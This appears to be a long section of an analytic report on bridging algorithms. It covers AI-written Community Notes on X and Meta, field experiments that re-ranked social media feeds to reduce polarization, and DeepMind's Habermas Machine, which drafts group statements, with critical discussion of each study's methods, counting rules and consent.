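In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an independent AI note writer for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Among centrist raters, the AI notes scored about 10 percentage points higher. This advantage shrank toward both political extremes, and faster on the right. Raters more often described the AI notes as neutral in language and well sourced.

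X displayed only 13 percent of the AI-written notes and 18 percent of the human-written ones. Li and Bakker attribute this partly to timing. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so where a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first and collected more ratings. When they recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. This small but statistically significant difference suggests that people found the AI notes more helpful, but it doesn't show that those notes were more accurate.

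In October 2026, DiResta reported that six accounts running the Community Writer, all operated by X, had written 55 percent of the notes rated helpful in September. One purpose of Community Notes had been to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, and DiResta argued that X had now reclaimed much of that power.

Miller and colleagues reply in effect that writing a note is different from deciding to show it. Human raters still make that decision, and the Community Writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as any other AI writer. This is a substantial safeguard, but it doesn't give everyone an equal chance of being heard. X's accounts generated about 240,000 drafts in June, of which raters found about 3,600 helpful, and outsiders would have to pay for data and models that X's engineers can use for free. DiResta knows these costs first-hand from building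 an AI note writer for the midterms, which *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta 2026) describes. Raters can reject the notes X's software proposes, but the notes that others lack the resources to write never reach them.

### Meta's version

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would adopt Community Notes, and it has since ended its third-party fact-checking program in the United States. Meta's *Community Notes*, an official page updated in September 2026, describes the same basic requirement for showing a note that X uses. The program is fully operating only in the United States. Meta has begun tests in 16 Latin American countries, where it does not yet publish notes and fact-checkers continue to work.

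The American results so far look thin. Laprevotte cites a figure from Meta that it published just 6 percent of proposed notes. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes on Instagram covered only 3 percent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. One website is a narrow basis for comparison, but a better sample would have to produce a much higher figure to suggest good coverage. The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since the switch. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes did appear on politicians' posts, though its title indicates that some of them weren't fact-checks.

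### From notes to ordinary posts

A Community Note appears beneath a post but does not change where the post appears. Ovadya's original proposal was more ambitious because it would change which posts people see.

X took a small step in that direction in June 2025. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reported that a few Community Notes contributors in the United States would start to see prompts on everyday posts, with questions such as whether a post was funny or helped unify people on a polarizing subject. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like. X did not notify the chosen contributors directly, though they could see the prompts. According to a statement quoted by Social Media Today, the ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help spotlight posts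 liked by people who normally disagree.

X's main feed still seems to favor conflict, despite the pilot. In August 2026, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reported on research into what the feed promotes. The next section describes field experiments in which academic researchers tested bridging in feeds of their own.

Applying the rule to whole feeds can make controversial topics less visible, an effect that is easy to miss when looking at one note at a time. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging raised the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it also pushed down links about controversial topics.

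Ranking by agreement across divides favors uncontroversial topics. A recipe can easily win approval from left and right, while even an unusually fair article about abortion will probably annoy many people on one side. If both compete in a single ranking, the recipe ranks higher, and readers get a calmer feed with less politics. This is a serious defect in a system meant to help people deliberate, because the ranking demotes the topics on which people most need to hear each other's reasons.

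Milli and colleagues suggest topic-aware bridging for platforms that want to keep all topics represented. A feed could, for example, compare articles about abortion only with one another, promote those that do best across the divide, and leave the topic's overall share of the feed unchanged. Someone would then have to decide what counts as a topic and how much space each should get. Ordinary bridging also affects how much space each topic gets, but as a side effect that nobody chose.

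### Who controls the rule

X and Meta set the rules for their own programs. X's rules include the 0.40 threshold, the single viewpoint line and the penalties that hold back notes with few ratings. Ovadya had proposed letting the people affected by ranking decide what it should reward. Contributors' ratings determine whether individual notes are shown, but the company controls the formula. Meta says it does not decide which notes get written or rated, though it removes notes that break its content rules.

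Contributors opt in. X requires six months on the platform, a verified phone number and a clean record (*From Birdwatch to Community Notes*, 2026), and Meta's conditions are similar. New contributors on X must earn a score of 5 by rating notes before they can write any. Their score rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. This requirement may screen out careless raters, but it also gives newcomers a reason to predict the consensus instead of reporting what they think. The software also uses contributors' ratings to infer their viewpoints.

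Readers never consented to how notes are selected, although they can request a note on a post. On Meta's platforms they can also like or dislike a published note, but this doesn't affect whether it stays up.

The author of a post has no say in whether it gets a note. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta notifies authors of a note. They cannot remove it, but they can ask for different contributors to review it. The note stays visible during the review and comes down if those contributors judge it unhelpful. Meta says a note does not limit who can see the post or how widely people can share it.

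X and Meta differ most in what outsiders can check. X publishes its algorithm and the data behind it so that anyone can audit them, and most of the criticism in this section comes from people who did. One public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, says outside criticism of the delays prompted X to test its new scoring method. Laprevotte describes Meta's algorithm as closed-source, and Meta's page says only that the company is working out how best to share information about the program's performance.

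## Field experiments that re-ranked social media feeds

Researchers outside a platform cannot change its ranking algorithm, but they can change the feed before it reaches someone's screen. A browser extension can intercept the posts a platform sends and, with the user's permission, reorder them, remove some or add others. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind, led by Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the US presidential election and inauguration, and its main sample was 9,386 people.

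The extension randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of five rankers, which were programs that rearranged posts. When a participant opened Facebook, X or Reddit in a desktop browser, the extension collected roughly the first 50 posts and sent their text to the researchers' server. There, the assigned ranker rearranged the posts and returned them half a second later. The control group's posts also went to the server, which returned them unaltered after the same delay.

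### How the five rankers scored posts

Two of the rankers used Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. Platforms and researchers have long used Perspective to detect toxic comments, and Jigsaw has since added classifiers for constructive traits. The other three rankers won a competition judged by academics.

- Uprank Bridging scored each post or comment on six traits: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. It sorted the feed by the average.
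- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic started from the same average. It then subtracted half of a score for fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage, and half of a score for toxicity, insults, identity attacks and threats.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed. GPT-4o, an LLM, picked out surprising posts, such as one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California. The ranker also used participants' survey answers to find posts they would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with.
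- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues. A smaller LLM rated each candidate from 1 to 5 on how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and again for an average Democrat. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the lower rating determined its priority.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to topics already in the person's feed, up to 15 percent of the posts seen in a day. A quarter of the selection came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the middle.

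The second ranker's subtraction can make a large difference. Suppose an angry, personal post scores 0.6 on the constructive traits, 0.8 on the fear and outrage group and 0.4 on toxicity. The first ranker gives it 0.6. The second gives it 0.6 - 0.4 - 0.2 = 0, which puts it below a bland post that scores 0.1 on the constructive traits and 0 on the others.

Like Community Notes, Diverse Approval requires approval from both sides, but it relies on an LLM's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would like instead of asking them. The team did not systematically check these predictions.

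### Small effects on polarization

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combined how warmly participants felt toward each party's voters with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. On the 100-point "feeling thermometer" for warmth, the gap between the parties averaged about 40 points and shrank by about 1.5. Stray and colleagues note that the gap in the United States has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the change reverses about two and a half years of that growth.

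The evidence for even this small effect is not strong. The result for the combined measure is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but the thermometer result is significant only at 10 percent. The team preregistered ten primary outcomes. If the rankers had no effect and the ten outcomes were independent, at least one result as strong as the one for the combined measure would still appear about one time in five. The estimates for all five rankers pointed toward less polarization, which is somewhat reassuring, but such agreement is more likely when every ranker is compared with the same control group.

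About half of the narrowing came from participants feeling less warm toward their own party. This counts as depolarization on the survey, but it is probably not what most people would picture.

The table gives each ranker's effects. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level, and a negative number under "user experience" means a worse experience.

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
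|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | -0.015 | -0.025 | -0.30 | +0.15 | -0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | -0.042* | -0.016 | -0.37* | +0.48* | -0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | -0.020 | -0.064* | -0.46* | +0.36* | -0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | -0.011 | -0.010 | +0.06 | -0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | -0.044* | -0.068* | -0.38* | +0.19 | -0.04 |
| All five, as reported | -0.027* | -0.038* | -0.37* | +0.32* | -0.20* |

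Of the five algorithms, only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" individually produced a statistically significant reduction in polarization. The experiment was too small to show whether these two worked better than the other three.

Stray and colleagues emphasize the increase in time on X because it suggests that a platform could reduce polarization without losing business. Participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X in the desktop browser, so the increase of 0.32 minutes is roughly a tenth. However, the reported totals for time match those for the two Perspective rankers alone almost to the third decimal place. A simple average of all five rankers would give an increase on X of about 0.13 minutes. The headline figure therefore seems to cover only the two Perspective rankers, and it leaves out the half-minute drop under Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to Community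 Notes.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences when asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers accounted for most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team had not tested the rankers enough on users beforehand, or that more news about the other side is "just kind of a downer."

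Re-ranking the feeds did not measurably change well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or estimates of the other party's support for violence. Knowledge of the news did not measurably change either, even among people whose feeds included extra news. General trust in other people, a registered secondary outcome, rose slightly.

### Who stayed, and who paid

More than 255,000 people started the screening survey, and about 17,000 installed the extension. Only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. The trial's public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), had allowed for up to 12,000 at that stage. People dropped out at about the same rate under every ranker, so dropout probably did not create the effect. But people who kept the extension for months in return for two $5 payments and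 a chance at $500 may respond differently from those who deleted it.

The sample also leaned left, with 62 percent identifying as Democrats or leaning Democratic. Polarization fell by about the same amount among Democrats and everyone else, so a more balanced sample would probably have produced a similar figure. Two other results differed by party. The decline in user experience came mainly from Democrats, while news knowledge fell by about 0.15 standard deviations among non-Democrats. The researchers tested many subgroups, so the fall in knowledge could be due to chance, but it deserves a follow-up because it is several times as large as the main effect on polarization.

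Jigsaw, whose staff built the Perspective classifiers and are among the paper's authors, paid for part of the study. The lead researchers chose the two Perspective rankers outside the competition. The paper nonetheless declares no competing interests. Still, the team had committed in advance to judging all five rankers together, which left less room to favor Jigsaw's product. Add News, which did not use Perspective, also did just as well.

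### Ranking hostile posts up or down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a shorter experiment on X, run in July and August 2024. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans with at least some politics in their feeds and asked them to use X every day in a browser. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains the method in detail.

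An LLM checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence, distrust of people in general and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four features counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered the treated participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted hostile posts from the feeds of other participants with the same politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

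Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Both results are significant at 5 percent, but the confidence intervals range from nearly zero to more than 4 points. The extension demoted an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day in the first experiment and added 11 in the second, so adding a few hostile posts seems to have had about as much effect as moving most of them out of view.

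Short surveys inside the feed also found about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and about 5 points more in the second. Sadness moved the same way. These emotional effects no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment. Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it is also unknown whether the warmer or colder feelings lasted.

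Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-point effect as similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found. But the 2.1 points measure only warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 points measure the gap between feelings toward the two parties, which includes participants' cooler feelings toward their own. The Stray study, which ran longer, found no statistically significant change in warmth toward the other party. Both studies found effects in the same direction, but the Stray study is a weaker replication of the Piccardi study than the comparison suggests.

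### Why other experiments found no effect

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. They replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, showed less content from like-minded sources, or removed political ads. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment conducted without X's cooperation. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky,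 positively. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not move to the left. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them more conservative activists, and some people followed those activists and kept seeing their posts after the algorithm was turned off. This could also explain why Meta's chronological feed changed nothing in 2020, since users had already spent years choosing accounts while using the algorithmic feed. However, people who prefer a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

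That explanation accounts for the results on opinions better than those on hostility, because switching X's algorithm on did not raise polarization either. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks the results differ because the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed can be just as hostile as an algorithmic one, and a post from the other side can be an insult. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile content directly, as did the more successful of the two Perspective rankers. This seems to be the best explanation available, but it fits Add News poorly, since that ranker chose posts from reliable sources and removed nothing.

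Imprecise estimates may also explain some of the disagreement. Based on a rough calculation from the reported p-value, the estimate for switching on X's algorithm has a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations. An effect as small as 0.027 standard deviations could easily have gone undetected.

### Hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiding toxic content worsened mental health in an experiment with 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension hid every post and comment that Perspective scored above 0.33 for toxicity, leaving no gap in the feed. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression had risen by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher.

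One control group lost the same share of posts at random and showed no such harm, so seeing fewer posts does not explain the result. Loneliness also rose in the treatment group, by 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people still learn from a friend's toxic post what their friends are arguing about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds came mostly from ordinary users and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit.

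Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being, even with the ranker that pushed toxic posts down. They used a general well-being questionnaire, which may have been less sensitive than clinical symptom scales. Their ranker also left the toxic posts further down the feed, where people could still find them. Piccardi and colleagues deliberately removed no posts, partly because of concerns about censorship, as co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*. The toxicity study had only 664 participants and needs repeating, but until then it is a good reason to demote posts rather than delete them. Jigsaw helped fund this study too, and the result did not support using its classifier to hide posts.

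### What the participants agreed to

Everyone whose feed changed in these studies had agreed to take part, unlike the people in the Facebook and Reddit experiments described earlier. Ethics boards approved the research, and participants could leave by uninstalling the extension, but they did not know which group they were in. The Zurich team could have used this kind of partial disclosure on Reddit. It seems to have worked in these studies. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 percent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that nobody had made.

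People can agree to an altered feed without agreeing to an attempt to change their feelings about a political party. Stray's team told recruits on the screening page that it was "trying to make a better user experience" and would "make small changes to which content you see." The page did not mention politics or polarization. The public registration listed affective polarization among the outcomes but kept the experimental design hidden until the trial ended. Some vagueness was necessary to avoid biasing the answers, but the researchers could have said that the changes might affect political attitudes without saying in which direction.

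Consent matters more for the people whom Piccardi and colleagues showed extra hostile posts. The extra posts made people angrier and sadder while they were reading and left them colder toward the other party afterward. These results count against the researchers' argument that the extra posts added no risk because they were already on X and the platform reorders feeds anyway. The harms were small, and people might well have accepted them for $20, but they could have done so only if someone had told them about the harms.

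People whose posts appeared in the feeds had not consented to the study. As in Facebook's 2012 experiment, they could lose part of their audience without knowing it, though the loss was usually trivial because each participant was only one reader. Stray's extension also recorded all 196 million items that participants saw in their algorithmic feeds, most of them presumably posted by people outside the study. The team plans to anonymize the data and release it to other researchers.

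### Applying the same change to everyone

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one of their rankers, because the change would reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Users who became less polarized might also share posts that are less polarizing, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. These predictions are plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals cannot test them.

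A platform-wide change would remove much of what made the experiment acceptable. People who disliked the new ranking could no longer uninstall it and keep using the site. If the platform kept no control group, nobody could tell whether the ranking still reduced polarization a year later, or whether it was making people lonelier. A demoted author would lose readers across the platform at once instead of one at a time. The incentive to write differently would extend from politicians to everyone else, including people with good reason to be angry.

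Perspective defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration toward those who seem to violate the author's values. A tenant's post about an illegal eviction could easily fit that definition. Moral outrage has a weight of only 1/18 in the ranker, but its scores correlate closely with those for scapegoating and alienation, which also lower a post's rank. Opposition to bipartisan cooperation is similarly respectable when the proposed compromise is bad. Piccardi and colleagues demoted a post only if it also had at least three other features, which protects a simple argument against compromise but perhaps not an angry one.

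Users could instead choose their own ranker. Members of Stray's team are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that would let people on Bluesky and related apps select or create such feeds. This would restore users' right to refuse. But a feed that people must choose may mostly attract those who already dislike hostility, so it would probably do less to reduce polarization across a country.

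Stray and colleagues anticipate the worry that their rankers would suppress disagreement. They say they want to make destructive conflict constructive, not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus. They draw on conflict resolution and on agonistic democratic theory, which treats political conflict as a permanent and valuable part of democracy. The rankers partly fit this aim. Challenging Stereotypes deliberately shows people posts they are likely to disagree with, and a well-argued attack on a policy could rank highly under either Perspective ranker.

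The results so far provide little evidence about whether conflict became more constructive. The team chose to measure this by affective polarization, empathy for the other party and support for political violence, and only polarization changed. Participants with altered feeds might have argued more fairly with their opponents, or just argued less. The 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote during the study could help to settle this, but the team had not yet analyzed them when it announced its results.

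## The Habermas Machine: drafting statements a group will endorse

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes new text, unlike the feed experiments, which rearranged existing posts. It takes in what each member of a small group thinks about a political question and drafts a statement for the whole group to endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported experiments with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

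Members of a group using the Habermas Machine never talk to one another. The researchers modeled the system on a "caucus mediator", who meets privately with each party to a dispute and then proposes something everyone might accept.

### From private opinions to a group statement

Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question.

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
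2. An LLM receives all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as if they were votes and keeps the winner. In the main experiments it repeated steps 2 to 4 so that members had several statements to compare.
5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the same counting rule picks a winner.
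6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements, which the members rank again.
7. Members say whether they prefer the initial winner or the revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind LLM from 2022. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predictor on earlier participants' rankings. The predictor gives each draft a score *s* for each member. By a standard formula, the chance that the member prefers draft X to draft Y is 1 / (1 + e^-(s_X - s_Y)), so a draft that scores one point higher has a 73 percent chance of being preferred.

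Members therefore vote only on drafts that have already won a simulated election. This hidden stage seems to matter more than the drafting. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, describes tests that removed parts of the system. These tests showed that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement.

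### How the counting rule can change the result

Suppose the model writes three drafts on the voting age. Draft A would lower it to 16 for all elections, draft B would do so for local elections only, and draft C would keep it at 18. The predictor expects three members to rank them A, B, C and the other two to rank them C, B, A.

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so A wins. (Sometimes no draft beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its weakest link.)

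A rule that protects the worst-placed member instead scores each draft by the lowest rank it receives. B wins because nobody ranks it below second, while A and C are each somebody's last choice.

The same five people with the same opinions would get a different "group statement" depending on a choice the designers made beforehand. Choosing A gives three people their favorite but attributes to the other two the position they like least. Choosing B lets two people deny the majority its first choice. Political theorists have defended both choices, and no technical test can settle which is right.

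DeepMind chose the Schulze method because it prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote, and an LLM asked for 16 drafts will often produce near-copies. If the system counted only first choices and the model wrote three versions of A, A's three supporters might each pick a different one, and C would win with two votes.

Using rankings also avoids comparing how strongly different people feel, which would reward anyone who exaggerates. But rankings give someone with a passing opinion the same weight as someone whose life the decision will change. Spang and Coeckelbergh make this objection in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. On the voting age, 16- and 17-year-olds have the most at stake, but all of the participants were adults.

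The choice of rule may matter less in practice than in this example. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the system that used predicted approval scores instead of rankings. The researchers found no measurable difference between a utilitarian rule, which counts everyone's approval equally, and a Rawlsian one, which considers only the least satisfied member. Perhaps the drafts were too alike for the rule to matter, since it can only choose among them.

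### The comparison with human mediators

Only 439 of the 5,734 participants took part in the comparison with human mediators. They formed 75 groups of six, and one randomly chosen member of each group served as the mediator. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus for every statement of theirs that the group preferred, worth up to about half their base pay. For each question, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine.

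Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for length (the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105).

This is a modest win over amateur mediators. The experiment included no professionals and left out the critique round, in which a skilled person might have done well. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. It found no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The machine also took only seconds, while a person took several minutes. Tessler and colleagues consider speed and scale more important than beating human mediators.

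In the main experiments, which included critiques, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 percent of the time. To test whether people simply liked a text they had worked on, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques, then showed them revised statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques, so the critiques improved the drafts.

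### How far opinions moved

Before and after each session, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high." The researchers subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. If four members agree and one disagrees, the result is 80 minus 20, or 60 points.

This measure of agreement rose by about eight points on average in the three main experiments, which had 1,692 participants. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises it by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to about one extra person joining the majority in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

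Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement. Their level of agreement did not change, even though they saw their fellow members' actual reasons, while the machine's users saw only a synthesis. The synthesis may have helped by making the common ground visible, or people may have moved toward it because it was presented as their group's view. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

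The effect may not depend on AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

Participants reported moving closer to the group's view in 30 percent of rounds and not changing their view in 60 percent. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. Many apparently felt the machine had put their existing view better than they had.

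### Minority views and members left out

A system that maximizes endorsement could write only for the majority. To test for this, the researchers used software to place each group statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree", and calculated how far it was toward the minority's end. Minorities made up 29 percent of the divided groups on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because members of the minority objected more to the first statement and the system adjusted to their objections.

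The measure is crude, because a text's place on the line accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. It also cannot show whether a statement included the minority's reasons or merely took a softer position.

Although the revised statements gave minorities extra weight, people moved toward the majority more often than away from it. Majorities grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and minorities in 20 to 26 percent. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people who saw more majority-leaning statements moved further toward the majority, so repetition alone probably does not explain the shift.

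The 2022 study tested more directly whether each person's contribution counts. Bakker and colleagues told participants that the statements combined everyone's opinions, but silently left some members' opinions out when the system wrote a statement. The excluded members agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale.

The drafts evidently responded to what individuals wrote. But ignoring someone's opinion completely made only half a point of difference. A member who mildly disagrees with a group statement has no good way to tell whether the system never received their opinion or considered it and found little support for it. An organizer could exclude awkward opinions without provoking much dissent.

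### An online citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website. For a more realistic test, DeepMind worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, to select a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase.

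Agreement within groups rose about as much as before. Every group discussed the same questions, so the researchers could also see whether separate groups shifted in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Evidence was weaker for increases in support for encouraging national pride (42 to 57 percent), raising the minimum wage (77 to 85) and reaching net zero emissions (75 to 80). Views on Brexit did not change.

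If a government acted on a 12-point shift on asylum from an hour-long session, the cause of that shift would matter. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further toward a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no statistically significant relationship. They write in their summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", which goes beyond the evidence. The estimated relationship was positive, with a p-value of 0.15, and the test may have been too weak to detect a modest bias. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so the results cannot show how opinions would have moved if people had discussed prisons and asylum without it.

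### Who set the terms, and what participants knew

The developers chose to have the Habermas Machine produce statements that as many group members as possible would endorse. A group could not ask for a clear account of its disagreements instead, though some statements described a range of views.

The developers also controlled the questions. They wrote 175 examples, had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more, and kept about 5,500 after checking them for safety, clarity and potential to prompt diverse discussion. For the assembly, they picked topics that earlier participants had rated as highly important, which gave the public some indirect influence.

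Participants gave informed consent, received more than the living wage, and knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. DeepMind's internal ethics committee approved the study. In surveys, participants said they had influenced the outcome most of the time and had almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These answers are encouraging, but people can report only the pressure they notice, and the members whom the 2022 system ignored did not know they were being ignored.

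Participants may also know that an algorithm wrote a statement without knowing how it chose that statement. In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to *Science*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. People who think an algorithm is neutral may not realize that a different counting rule could have selected a different statement. Other theorists object to the whole approach. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, for instance, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that it relegates humans to a secondary role.

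The experiments did not measure what participants thought of one another. Two people could endorse the same paragraph and remain just as hostile to each other, or never realize they had disagreed. The experiments also did not test whether the agreement lasted, since the final ratings came at the end of the session. Nothing depended on the outcome, so participants had little reason to hold out, bargain or lie.

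### Risks that the developers acknowledge

In their 2026 paper, the developers discuss many of these problems and divide fairness into three parts: which drafts the system generates, how well it predicts each person's ranking, and how it counts the rankings.

When generating drafts, the 2024 system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure that the drafts covered the group's range of views. If all 16 drafts lean the same way, even an ideal counting rule will pick one that leans that way.

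The developers compare a model that mispredicts some members' rankings to a confusing ballot. LLMs tend to be less accurate with people who write in nonstandard English or another language, and such errors could deprive those people of part of their vote without anyone noticing. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. This would also let the people affected see the most influential part of the system.

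Statements get harder to verify as groups grow. Five people can compare a statement with their five opinions, but nobody can easily tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that the model made up. Maximizing endorsement in a large group might also produce short, bland statements. One proposed remedy is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find a statement for each table, combine those statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results into one. People could check the statements at every level.

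This arrangement would be easier to inspect, but it could distort the count. If each level followed its majority, a position could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. Drafting compromises at each level would reduce this distortion, but whoever assigned people to tables would still have some power over the result.

The system also assumes that people write what they really think. In the voting-age example, if the system protects the worst-placed member, one supporter of A can remove B's advantage by pretending to hate B, which makes B somebody's last choice too. The Schulze method is more robust in this case, because A wins whatever the two supporters of C pretend. Tessler and colleagues warn that participants could learn to manipulate the outcome through repeated use, even without understanding the system in detail, and call for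 tests that deliberately try to manipulate it.

The system might also manipulate participants. The developers would like future systems to supply information and coach people in expressing their views, but they acknowledge that one-on-one coaching builds rapport and so adds a risk of manipulation. They say that AI should not manipulate people into agreement, and that its statements should be proposals for people to accept or reject. They do not provide a test for whether a system is manipulating people, and they leave open who should train and run such systems.

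They also worry that people will distrust a fair system just because it is an algorithm, and they recommend explaining how it works. Cohen and Kugelberg worry about the opposite error, unwarranted trust, but a good explanation would help with both.

### Newer models and AI representatives

All the experimental results come from a system published in 2024 and built on a model that was already dated. Current LLMs would almost certainly write better drafts, but they might not make better predictions. In 2024, DeepMind's small predictor, trained for this one task, outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model given only instructions. Nobody appears to have repeated the main experiments with human groups and a newer model.

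The most similar later deployment gives people a smaller role. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Michiel Bakker, who worked on the Habermas Machine, is a co-author. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and can then join discussions while the user is away. The agents write and rank candidate statements, then use the Schulze method to choose a winner. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations.

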